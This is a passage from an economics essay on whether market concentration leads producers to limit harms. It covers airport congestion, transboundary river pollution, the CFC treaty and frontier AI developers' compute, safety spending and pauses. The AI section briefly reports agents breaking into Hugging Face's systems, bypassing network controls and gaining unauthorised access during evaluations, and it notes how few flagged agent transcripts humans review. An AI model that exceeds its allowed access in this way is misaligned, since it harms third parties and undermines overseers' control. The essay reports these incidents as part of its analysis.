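Data from more years give little support to the idea that concentration reduces delays. Brueckner had found that, among 25 busy airports in 1999, the more concentrated ones had fewer delayed flights. Bilotkach and Lakew (2019), in *Causes and Effects of Air Traffic Delays*, got the same result for 1999 but not for 1994, and in 2004 and 2009 the more concentrated airports had more delayed flights. They then followed 232 airports from 1993 to 2009. At the larger ones, rising concentration tended to accompany more delayed flights, although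 the length of the delays varied less. A 10 percent rise in the concentration index also reduced the proportion of delay that airlines attributed to their own operations, but by less than half a percent.

An airline has more reason to reduce congestion by spreading its flights over a longer bank (a cluster of arrivals or departures at a hub) when the other planes in the bank are its own. Ater tested this with schedules from 16 hubs in October 2000, comparing banks in which one airline ran nearly all the flights with banks that airlines shared. A one-standard-deviation increase in concentration made departing banks 5.6 minutes longer and arriving banks 7.7 minutes longer. The extra space cut delays by 0.4 minutes per departing flight and 0.75 minutes per arriving flight. Dominant airlines may well have had other reasons for choosing longer banks, so Ater used their control of airport gates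 to help isolate the effect of concentration.

Joseph Daniel used similar evidence to reach the opposite conclusion. In a 1995 study of Minneapolis–St Paul, he modelled the queues and found that Northwest, the hub airline, bunched its flights more tightly than an airline would if it took congestion into account. Daniel and Harback (2008) applied the method to 27 airports and found that airlines internalised congestion at only a few. But Mayer and Sinai would also expect tight bunching from an airline that takes the delay into account and values short connections more. How to interpret Daniel's evidence depends on how much those connections are worth, which is difficult to observe.

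Large airlines probably take some account of the delay they cause themselves. Ater's evidence is the most persuasive because it shows how they do it. But the benefit is small, at most a few minutes off an average loss of 30 minutes, even when one airline replaces several.

### When small rivals fill the gap

Daniel also had a theoretical reason to doubt that a dominant airline would limit its flights at busy hours. If it gives up a flight, a smaller airline may add one, leaving the airport as crowded as before. Brueckner and Van Dender (2007), in *Atomistic Congestion Tolls at Concentrated Airports?*, show that this argument and Brueckner's own follow from the same model and differ only in their assumptions about how other airlines respond.

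In a simple example with invented numbers, each flight at an airport earns $12,000 a day before congestion costs. Each flight adds $100 to the congestion cost of every flight, including itself. With 60 flights, each one bears a congestion cost of $6,000 and makes a profit of $6,000. The example assumes that passengers pay exactly what a trip is worth to them, so the airlines' combined profit equals the whole gain to society.

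| Airlines at the airport | Flights a day | Congestion cost per flight | Combined profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One airline | 60 | $6,000 | $360,000 |
| Two equal airlines, each taking the other's schedule as fixed | 80 | $8,000 | $320,000 |
| A leader that foresees the response of one smaller rival | 90 | $9,000 | $270,000 |
| A leader and a competitive fringe | 120 | $12,000 | $0 |

A single airline chooses the best number of flights because it bears all the congestion. Two equal airlines each count half of it and schedule too many. In the last row, the leader faces a competitive fringe of many small airlines, each with so few flights that it ignores its own effect on congestion. The leader may run most of the flights at the airport, yet the outcome is as bad as if no airline counted any of the congestion. Suppose it has 80 of the 120 flights:

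1. The leader cancels 10 flights. That reduces the congestion cost to $11,000 per flight, so its remaining 70 flights would earn $70,000 between them.
2. But a new flight would now also earn $1,000, so small airlines add flights.
3. They continue until there is no profit left in adding another, which happens when the total is back to 120.
4. The leader has given up 10 flights and the congestion is the same as before. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to cancel them.

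The small airlines also keep the leader from raising fares by cutting flights, so they both help and hurt passengers.

At the best schedule of 60 flights, one more flight would cost the others a total of $6,000. If two equal airlines share the airport, each should pay a toll of $3,000 a flight, since each already takes half the cost into account. If a leader competes with a fringe of small airlines, every airline, including the leader, should pay the full $6,000. Brueckner and Van Dender cite an estimate by Morrison and Winston (2006) that charging every airline the full toll would do relatively little damage, even if large airlines do take into account the congestion they impose on their own flights.

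A fringe of small airlines may not replace every flight the leader cancels, because some passengers may prefer the leader for its frequent-flyer points or because only it flies direct. If *s* is the leader's own share of the congestion and *r* is the fraction of its cancelled flights that rivals replace, the model implies that the leader takes into account a fraction *s* × (1 − *r*) of the harm from an extra flight.

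| Flights that rivals replace | Harm counted by an airline with 80 percent of flights |
|---|---|
| None | 80 percent |
| Half | 40 percent |
| Nine in ten | 8 percent |
| All | None |

A large producer therefore has a strong reason to hold back only if it bears much of the harm itself and its rivals will not expand in response. The own-share rule for the fish farms covered only the first condition, since no farm there responded to another's filtering by polluting more.

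The wheat farmer meets both parts. His neighbours can't plough the strips he leaves, and he gives up too little wheat to raise the price and tempt them to plant more. An oil company may meet the first part and fail the second, because its neighbours can pump some of the oil it leaves. This explains why a large landowner might protect his soil without consulting anybody, while a large oil company would still want an agreement.

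It is uncertain whether large airlines meet the second part. Brueckner and Van Dender think seats on different airlines are close substitutes, which would put *r* near 1. But they doubt that airlines can be small enough to ignore congestion and still numerous enough to replace everything a leader gives up. At hubs, Mayer and Sinai found almost no relationship between when the hub airline flies and when other airlines fly (a correlation of −0.05). If small airlines quickly filled every gap in the leader's schedule, the correlation should be strongly negative. This suggests *r* is well below 1 from hour to hour, though the response could be larger if a leader gave up its busiest slots permanently.

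A limit on the total number of flights avoids the problem, because small airlines can't add flights when a large one cuts back. New York's LaGuardia had such a limit, and no airline there was dominant. When the government lifted the limit, airlines quickly added flights, and LaGuardia soon accounted for about a quarter of delays of more than 15 minutes in the United States.

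## Rivers and ozone-depleting chemicals: harm that crosses borders

A single government can limit an airport's flights, but at least two governments control a river that crosses a border. The upstream government can let its towns pollute water that only people across the border will use. Rivers are useful for studying free riding between governments because water flows one way, so it is clear who harms whom.

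### Countries and American states

*International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* (2001), by the economist Hilary Sigman, compares pollution at United Nations monitoring stations on international and domestic rivers. Sigman found signs that free riding makes international rivers considerably dirtier, but her estimates change when the analysis allows for lasting differences between countries. Part of the gap may therefore come from differences between countries that share rivers and those that don't. Local conditions, such as a busy port near a border, might also cause pollution regardless of who governs the area.

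Dams follow a similar pattern. *Damming the Commons* (Olmstead and Sigman, 2015) found more major dams in areas some distance upstream of foreign countries, and some evidence that water treaties and multinational finance reduce this free riding. *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman, 2002) suggests that neighbours that trade more with each other pollute their shared rivers less, but the effect is small.

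*Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies* (Sigman, 2004) avoids much of the problem with geography by following the same places in the United States over time. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, a factory or sewage works needs a permit to discharge waste into a river. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issues the permits unless it has authorised the state to do so. States took over at different times, so Sigman could compare the water at a monitoring station before and after the state upstream gained control. She measured water quality with an index of five common pollutants, using data from 501 stations from 1973 to 1995.

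Water quality was 4 percent lower downstream of a state authorised to run its own programme. Sigman found no such decline inside the authorised states, so they don't seem to have been laxer everywhere. Where a river formed the border between two states, quality was 6 percent lower if at least one was authorised, but that result was less robust.

The decision moved from a federal agency responsible for people on both sides of the border to a state government that answers only to people on one side. The decision-maker's own share of the harm therefore fell, even though no state changed size. Federal standards still applied, but states had wide discretion in applying them. Sigman cites a government audit that found permit limits for sewage works of similar size differing by several orders of magnitude. A common rule may therefore not stop free riding if each member is responsible for its own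 enforcement.

Using a survey of what people would pay for cleaner water, Sigman estimated the environmental cost of free riding to downstream households at $17 million in 1983. Another estimate based on the same survey valued the Clean Water Act as a whole at $11 billion a year. The cost of free riding was small by comparison, and Sigman thinks the benefits of local control might outweigh it.

### Redrawn borders in Brazil

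Brazil's municipalities can zone land, fine polluters and extend sewers. Lenient rules and generous federal subsidies encouraged districts to break away and form new municipalities. According to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments* (2026), the number of municipalities rose from 4,124 in 1988 to 5,507 in 1996, when a constitutional amendment effectively stopped the splits.

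A simple example shows why splitting a county might make its river dirtier. Suppose sewage does equal harm along each of the next 10 kilometres of river and none after that, and a county has 20 kilometres of river with people spread evenly along it. Sewage from the upstream half does all its harm inside the county, while sewage from the downstream half does, on average, half its harm there, so 75 percent of the total harm falls inside the county. If the county splits in the middle, sewage from the upstream half also does half its harm, on average, beyond its new county's border, and the share of harm that falls inside the county where the sewage originates drops to 50 percent.

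Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, tested this with 5,989 readings from 372 pairs of monitoring stations between 1990 and 2007. They measured biochemical oxygen demand, the oxygen microbes use to break down the organic waste in a litre of water. Clean water measures 2 milligrams or less and raw sewage 300 or more. The average in their data was about 3.5.

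When a county splits, the same stretch of river crosses more borders than before, and a station that was far from the county's downstream edge may now be near it. The river, the hills and the station don't move, so redrawn borders come close to an experiment. Comparing small counties with large ones would mix up the effect of size with everything else that differs between them.

But the splits weren't random. Areas that split were more urban and had more electricity than others, and they may have been growing in ways that would have polluted the water anyway. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore allowed for trends at each location and ran two further checks. They looked for the same pattern in the years before each split, when it shouldn't have existed yet. They also compared splits with one another, since some moved a border much closer to a station than others did.

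| Change in pollution, percent | Main estimates | Same places before the split | Allowing for the decision to split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra border the river crosses | +3.2 to +3.9 | +2.1 to +2.3 (not significant) | +4.8 to +5.5 |
| Each kilometre nearer the downstream border | +1.5 to +1.8 | −5.2 (not significant) | +1.0 to +1.4 (not significant) |

The effect of an extra border is strongest when places that split are compared with each other, but the estimate for the years before the split is nearly two-thirds as large as the main one, so some of the deterioration may already have been under way. The effect of distance does not appear before the split, but it weakens when the analysis allows for the decision to split. Together, the two results make a good case that fragmentation increased pollution, though the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Lipscomb and Mobarak estimate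 that a typical split raised pollution at a station by about 9 percent, which would bring an average reading close to 4, the limit for recreational use.

The likely mechanism is zoning. Satellite images show that night-time lights grew slightly more along the downstream stretches of counties, which suggests mayors let settlements without sewers grow there. Pollution from soil erosion, which mayors can't easily steer towards a border, showed no strong pattern of this kind.

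Brazil has since encouraged committees in which upstream and downstream counties negotiate over a river. Lipscomb and Mobarak could not detect the usual rise in pollution towards the border where a committee was operating, but they had only 339 readings from 23 stations in such places, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that rise. They also write that the border effect disappears when neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, but their table doesn't seem to support this. It shows that sharing a party changes a 3 percent effect by only about 0.1 percentage points.

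None of this carries over directly to firms. Splitting a firm gives each half a rival, which can change its prices, its output and how much it hurries, whereas splitting a county leaves the same people beside the same river and creates no competition for customers. A county that merges with its neighbour also takes on the people it used to harm, but two chemical companies that merge may still send all their waste to people outside both companies. The county splits also reduced each county's own share and increased the number of governments that would have to agree, so the estimates can't separate those two effects.

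### The makers of CFCs

An upstream county is not harmed by the sewage that flows out of it. But when a large country emits gases that mix through the whole atmosphere, it suffers part of the damage itself, as the fish farms do from the waste in their bay.

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases could destroy the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Governments agreed in Montreal in September 1987 to limit CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that the treaty would halve their use by the end of the century. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and every country eventually joined.

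A few companies and countries made most of the world's CFCs. The United States had five producers in the mid-1980s, and the largest, DuPont, had about half of the American market and a quarter of the world market. The European Community made roughly 45 percent of the world's CFCs and the United States about 30 percent, with Japan and the Soviet Union next. If the Community is counted as one producer, the concentration index for countries was about 0.3, close to that of three equal producers. The industry was also small. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* valued the market at $2.7 billion a year in 1988.

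### Worth doing alone

In 1988 the EPA published a cost-benefit analysis that compared the treaty with a case in which only the United States made the same cuts. The figures are in billions of 1985 dollars and cover only the United States.

| | The United States acts alone | The treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 1,363 | 3,575 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 |
| Net gain | 1,342 | 3,554 |

Most of the benefit came from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, so the totals are very uncertain. But they would have to be wrong by a factor of 65 to change the conclusion about acting alone. In Olson's terms, the United States was large enough to make the group "privileged".

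The low cost of the cuts seems to have mattered more here than the size of the United States. Suppose a country a tenth as large, and otherwise similar, had made the same proportional cuts. It would have paid a tenth of the cost, or $2.1 billion. Its cuts would have done a tenth as much good, and its share of that good would have been a tenth as large, so its benefit would have been a hundredth of the American one, or about $14 billion. That is still more than six times the cost. On this rough reckoning, even a country of about 4 million people would have broken even, despite receiving only a small share of the good its cuts did.

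The calculation fits other evidence on why countries cut CFCs. In a 1997 article, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that the cuts countries had made by the end of the 1980s were consistent with each pursuing its own interest. If self-interest drove those cuts, the treaty's early terms partly reflected what its members would have done anyway. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for the later phase-out in poor countries, which had used few CFCs and wanted cheap refrigerators.

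### DuPont's change of position

A country can have reasons to act that a company lacks. Controls would prevent a large number of cancers among Americans, but only a minute fraction of those would be among DuPont's shareholders, and the company resisted controls for years. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, the company suspended its research on alternatives once Ronald Reagan became president because it expected no political pressure. In 1987 it told Congress that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". After the treaty, its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to the Senate that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts, in a letter quoted in the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Within weeks of that letter, in March 1988, DuPont called for a total phase-out.

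A scientific panel had just reported that ozone was declining over the northern hemisphere, which probably affected the timing. But DuPont had accepted the idea of international limits in 1986, before the report. Maxwell (1997) gives a commercial explanation: CFCs were becoming less profitable, DuPont had already identified promising alternatives, and international regulation would create a market for them.

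An invented example shows why such a company would support a treaty and oppose a national rule, even if it ignored its share of the damage. The company earns $30 million a year from CFCs. It has a substitute that costs several times as much to make, so nobody will buy it while CFCs are on sale. If only this company stops making CFCs, or only its own country bans them, foreign rivals take many of its customers. If every country bans them, customers have to buy the substitute, and the company earns $50 million a year.

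Rivalry between companies helped efforts to protect the ozone layer, whereas in the AI racing models it adds to the danger. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how DuPont and its British competitor ICI first opposed a binding agreement, then supported one, and then raced to sell substitutes worldwide. Maxwell thinks regulators benefited because some producers stood to gain more than others from the new rules. A cartel of identical companies with no substitutes to sell might have opposed the rules more stubbornly.

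Concentration could still have contributed indirectly. Large chemical companies could afford years of research and could expect patents to earn them a return on it. At first, a few multinationals controlled the patents on making hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), one of the main groups of substitutes, according to C2ES (2015), a climate policy organisation. Other companies, including some in developing countries, later developed their own processes, and their competition limited the price of HFCs.

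### Penalties and payments

The treaty could take effect only when at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no country had to risk cutting back with only a few small partners. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling CFCs to them. They also agreed to restrict imports from non-members of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A country that stayed out would have lost another market for these goods each time another country joined.

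These restrictions are a plausible reason why the treaty grew far beyond the three members that the simplest model of stable coalitions allows. This explanation is hard to test. Every country joined, so members had little occasion to use the penalties for long, and it is difficult to tell whether the threat of penalties persuaded countries to join or whether they would have joined anyway.

Poorer countries got more time and money. For halons, a related group of chemicals used to put out fires, *Montreal Protocol*, an encyclopedia article, gives a phase-out date of 1994 for industrial countries and 2010 for developing ones. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. It was to have $160 million for its first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had objected to joining without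 financial help, so their joining is fairly direct evidence that payments mattered, at least for two countries whose future demand could have undone much of the benefit. The fund was tiny compared with what the United States alone expected to gain.

### Telling the causes apart

The Montreal Protocol is a single case, and most of the factors that might explain its outcome were present together: a few large countries bore enough damage to act, a few companies had substitutes to sell, only a few governments had to agree on the main terms, and countries outside the treaty faced trade restrictions. We can't observe the same negotiations with forty CFC producers or without the trade restrictions, so nobody can say how much each factor contributed.

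The industry was already concentrated in 1974, and the United States was already a large country with much to lose, yet the treaty came thirteen years later. Having few producers was therefore not enough. The main changes in between were in the science, including the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and in the prospects for substitutes. Having few producers may still have been necessary, because a condition that never changed can make success possible without explaining its timing.

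Every country joined, which also shows that governments can sustain a treaty among more than a handful of countries. It is much weaker evidence that they could do so when the precaution is expensive.

### Why greenhouse gases are harder

In 2024 China produced about 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, the United States 11 percent, India 8, the European Union 6 and Russia 5, according to the European Commission's EDGAR database. The concentration index is about 0.11, roughly what it would be if nine emitters had equal shares, so emissions are less concentrated than CFC production was but far from evenly spread.

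The difference in costs is much larger. Suppose a dollar spent on cutting emissions prevents $5 of damage worldwide. A country that bears 10 percent of the damage saves only 50 cents for itself, so it would rather leave the cut to others. By the EPA's figures, each dollar spent on cutting CFCs returned $65 to the United States alone. Some cuts in greenhouse gases save money or clean up local air, so countries have reason to make those anyway, but they have an incentive to leave the expensive ones to others.

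CFCs were also a small product with a limited number of uses, while fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Solar panels and electric cars are now good substitutes for many purposes, but emissions from steel, cement, long flights and cattle are harder to cut. DuPont could replace one line of chemicals with another, but a coal company usually has no comparable substitute to sell, so it has little reason to welcome a common rule.

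A government could control CFCs at a few factories, whereas greenhouse gases come from billions of engines, boilers, fields and animals. It can still regulate the smaller number of companies that extract fossil fuels. In a 2025 count, the research group InfluenceMap traced half of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cement in 2023 to 36 companies. Having relatively few producers makes the fuel easier to tax or count, but not cheaper to give up. Trade penalties, like those of a climate club, are also harder to design when almost everything a country exports took energy to make.

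The HFCs that replaced CFCs do little harm to the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments agreed to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol, even though the harm was now to the climate. The industry was again small and close to having substitutes, and negotiators could build on the protocol's existing fund and trade rules. This suggests that the cost of avoiding a harm matters more to reaching agreement than the type of harm, although the case is not an independent test because it relied on the same institutions.

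## AI companies: concentration, safety spending and conduct

Frontier AI has a handful of large producers, as CFC production did in the 1980s. A few have begun to publish figures about themselves, and in 2026 several paused work or promised to. Their behaviour can therefore be compared with the models' predictions, although the evidence is thin and comes largely from the companies.

### Five developers and several markets

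*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates the computing power of the five largest American developers in December 2025. The estimates cover research, training and serving customers, and are given in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, thousands | 90 percent range | Share of the five, percent |
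|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI (also called xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 10 |

The concentration index for these five is 0.22, the same as for about 4.5 developers of equal size. The estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta, which divide their chips among many businesses. But moving Google DeepMind from the bottom of its range to the top raises the index only from 0.22 to 0.24.

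The choice of market affects measured concentration much more. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024.

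Revenue is more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2024) puts OpenAI's share of 2023 spending on generative AI at 39 percent, Microsoft's at 30 percent and Google's at 7 percent. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's models, so the concentration index for that year depends on whether the two count as one producer. The indexes below are calculated from these figures.

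| Market | Concentration index |
|---|---|
| Computing power used by the five developers | 0.22 |
| The world's AI computing power, by user | 0.03 to 0.06, if the other users are small |
| The world's AI computing power, by owner | at least 0.10 |
| AI revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and the six Chinese companies | at least 0.41 |
| Spending on generative AI in 2023, by seller | at least 0.25 |
| The same spending, with Microsoft's sales counted as OpenAI's | at least 0.48 |

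The first row is the most useful for studying a race because it covers the companies that could plausibly win. The last row better indicates how many customers a flaw in one company's models would reach. Chip ownership matters to a government that wants to enforce a limit, because five owners are easier to inspect than everyone who rents chips from them.

High market shares have not lasted long in this industry. In early 2024, Vipra and Korinek considered only OpenAI and Google DeepMind to be at the frontier, and their chart of market shares counted Anthropic among the "others". In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis by the commentator thezvi of the company's October filing to go public.

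The developers are also less separate than the table suggests. Google competes with Anthropic, owns non-voting shares in it, and has contracts to sell it $111 billion of computing power. SpaceXAI competes with Anthropic and rents chips to it. According to a filing by SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, quoted by Willison (2026), the rent was $1.25 billion a month and either side could end the agreement on 90 days' notice. Anthropic has since agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is nearly as much as Anthropic's average monthly spending on all computing power in the third quarter.

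Google and SpaceXAI lose something if Anthropic fails, much as overlapping owners lose when a rival does badly in López and Vives' model. This should weaken the contest effect a little. It also means a merger might change their incentives by less than the index implies.

### How close the followers are

An AI developer that withholds a dangerous capability can face the same difficulty as an airline with a competitive fringe, because smaller rivals may supply it instead. These rivals include companies that release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put these models four months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI estimated that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, with a model from the Chinese company Z.ai leading the open-weight models. The two figures measure different abilities, so they don't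 show that the gap is growing.

A leading company that refuses to sell a hacking tool may therefore keep it out of general circulation for about half a year, which could be long enough to fix the weaknesses it would exploit. A pause of several years by the leaders would achieve much less if the followers kept going.

If the leaders slowed down, however, the followers would probably slow down too, because some of their progress depends on methods and models that the leaders have released. They would also find it hard to take the lead, which requires far more resources than copying last year's frontier models. Chinese companies own just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

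### What is known about safety spending

The most specific figure for safety investment covers one week of computing use at Anthropic. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that safety took about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, and 12 percent of the computing power used for research carried out by AI systems themselves. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, gives the same numbers as a range of 6 to 12 percent for "safety monitoring", which suggests a narrower activity. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* agrees with Soni.

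Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 and had $16.3 billion in revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. If two-thirds of that spending went to research, and 6 percent of the research share went to safety, Anthropic spent roughly $360 million on computing for safety, or 2 percent of revenue. Both assumptions could be well off.

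The estimate leaves out salaries, and some safety research depends much more on people than on chips. Anthropic also classified work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. On the other hand, the company decides which work counts as safety, and some of that work also makes its products easier to sell.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, found no figure for safety spending in Anthropic's draft prospectus. The company told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear, but that it expected the market to reward trustworthy systems. The filing gives a total staff of about 5,300, and a count of those who work mainly on safety would be a useful addition.

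Pledges are hard to compare with these figures because they use different totals. A company that pledges a share of the computing power it has at the time can keep its promise even if safety becomes a tiny part of its work. In 2023 OpenAI promised to use, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then for controlling very capable AI. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so 20 percent of the 2023 amount was only about 1 percent of the 2025 amount.

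Human attention to AI work is another safety resource to measure. Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) report in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of the agents' work a week, of which people review about 50. They complain that companies disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and on their own metrics. Without a common measure, nobody can test whether larger developers spend proportionally more on safety than smaller ones.

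Outside ratings grade AI companies' policies and practices more readily than their spending. The blogger itbb reports in *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* that an independent grade for Anthropic fell to 1.7 in October 2025 and stayed there while the company's value rose by more than $900 billion. Investors evidently cared more about other things, such as demand for Anthropic's models.

### Where more safety work would come from

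Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines whether chips for safety research should be taken from serving customers or from training a stronger model. The paper's model covers the same takeoff period as Gan's racing model, but has a single developer under a regulator. Gan assumes that the developer initially devotes half of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to serving customers.

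Taking chips from customers for safety research doesn't delay advances in capability, while taking them from capability research does, which gives safety researchers more time to prepare for each advance. But it also prolongs the takeoff period, so customers wait longer for the chips that capability research will no longer need once it ends. Which source involves the smaller sacrifice depends on how much customers would gain from those chips.

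In the next table, customers lose the same total value of service in both of the last two rows. All entries are percentages.

| | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting split | 50 | 5 | 45 | 75 |
| Best fixed split if customers can use the freed chips | 50 | 14.8 | 35.2 | 58 |
| Best fixed split if they cannot | 40.7 | 14.3 | 45 | 55 |

Nearly tripling safety's share of the developer's chips lowers the risk by 17 to 20 percentage points. The effect is limited because half of what the developer learns about safety in this model needs no extra chips, and the rest has diminishing returns. If the developer puts more than a third of its chips into safety at the start and reduces the share later, the risk falls to 51 percent with the same loss to customers, because early safety knowledge protects against every later danger.

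A developer that already devotes most of its chips to capability research can give some up without slowing down much. In the baseline, once capability research uses more than about 64 percent of the chips, taking chips from it involves the smaller sacrifice, whatever customers could do with the freed chips. According to Anthropic's accounts, paying customers took at most 38 percent of its computing costs in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 62 percent and 73 percent for everything else.

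Based on those accounts, Gan concludes that extra safety work should now come from slowing capability research. But the remainder also includes use by free users and the company itself, so the true research share could still be below 64 percent. The answer also depends heavily on how quickly additional service loses value to customers.

This model represents competition between developers only by a 12-month limit on delay. In practice, a company loses sales if it takes chips from customers, but it may fall behind its rivals if it takes them from capability research. It may therefore take them from customers even when slowing research would do less harm overall. The compute split also seems to depend on rivalry. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on their pace.

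### Pauses after something went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks. In late September, it announced a broader pause for its most capable models after another agent bypassed its network controls. That week it also held back a new model that had done badly in safety evaluations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

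In a similar case, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors*. The company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, and disclosed in its October filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns.

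The developers probably paused because they would have borne some of the harm themselves. The victims were identifiable companies and government bodies that could sue, complain to regulators or stop buying. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic warned investors of lawsuits over harm caused by its models. Developers would also struggle to sell banks an agent that breaks into other people's systems, so they had a commercial reason to fix it even without legal liability.

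The pauses show that competition doesn't always prevent a company from stopping, but the racing models imply that they did little harm to a developer's competitive position. Using Gan's estimate of how much a lead matters, losing half a month would reduce a developer's odds against a rival by about 4 percent. Stopping for a year, which no company has tried, would reduce them by 60 percent.

They also came after incidents. How a company responds to a break-in it has to explain to the victim is weak evidence of how it would treat a remote chance of catastrophe.

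Concentration probably did not cause the pauses, because the number of leading developers was about the same before and after them. The two companies that paused in the same summer had both just discovered the same kind of problem, so the timing is not strong evidence of coordination.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its safety policy's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In an interview that itbb quotes, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead".

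This is close to how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model when everyone can see who is ahead. The leader takes full precautions when its lead is large and fewer when it is small. The contest effect therefore explains the change well, but a company that cared only about the world's safety could adopt the same policy if it thought a pause would hand the lead to someone more careless.

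Whether that argument is right depends on how careful the rivals are. In Gan's racing model, a developer that slows down on its own reduces the risk, but all the developers in the model are equally careful. A pause by a company much safer than its rivals could do harm. Anthropic has an interest in believing that it is such a company.

Money is another possible explanation. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the month it changed the policy, and investors might have been reluctant to fund a company that had promised to stop. Investors fear a pause largely because competitors would carry on, so this explanation is difficult to separate from rivalry.

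Anthropic has since asked for a common rule. In June it said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow down (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*). On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Ten days later Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model. As thezvi reads the October filing, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

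This fits Bueno de Mesquita's explanation of why company leaders call for regulation while they race, though it may look like hypocrisy. But a promise to slow down if everybody else does requires nothing of a company until everybody else agrees, so an insincere company could make the same promise. The evaluators are better evidence of sincerity, because they burden the company now and could find problems that embarrass it.

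Other leaders took positions that suited their businesses, though that doesn't prove business was the reason. According to Ghaffary, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg favoured independent evaluators. Nvidia sells AI chips, and slower development would require fewer of them. Meta was fourth in computing power, and an agreement to slow down might have kept it behind its competitors.

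Anthropic's contracts may also make it harder to slow down. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted by thezvi, reports that the company owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, most of which it can't cancel. That comes to roughly $4 billion to $5 billion a month, whether or not it trains anything. But Anthropic says it can shift computing power between research and customers, and that demand has usually exceeded supply. A pause in capability research would let it serve more customers, at least until a rival offered them a better model.

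Smaller precautions, such as human checks on AI agents, face the same pressure. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sessions of its Claude agents spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Each check delays the work, and the faster the agents become, the more progress a company gives up by keeping a person in charge.

### An agreement among six companies

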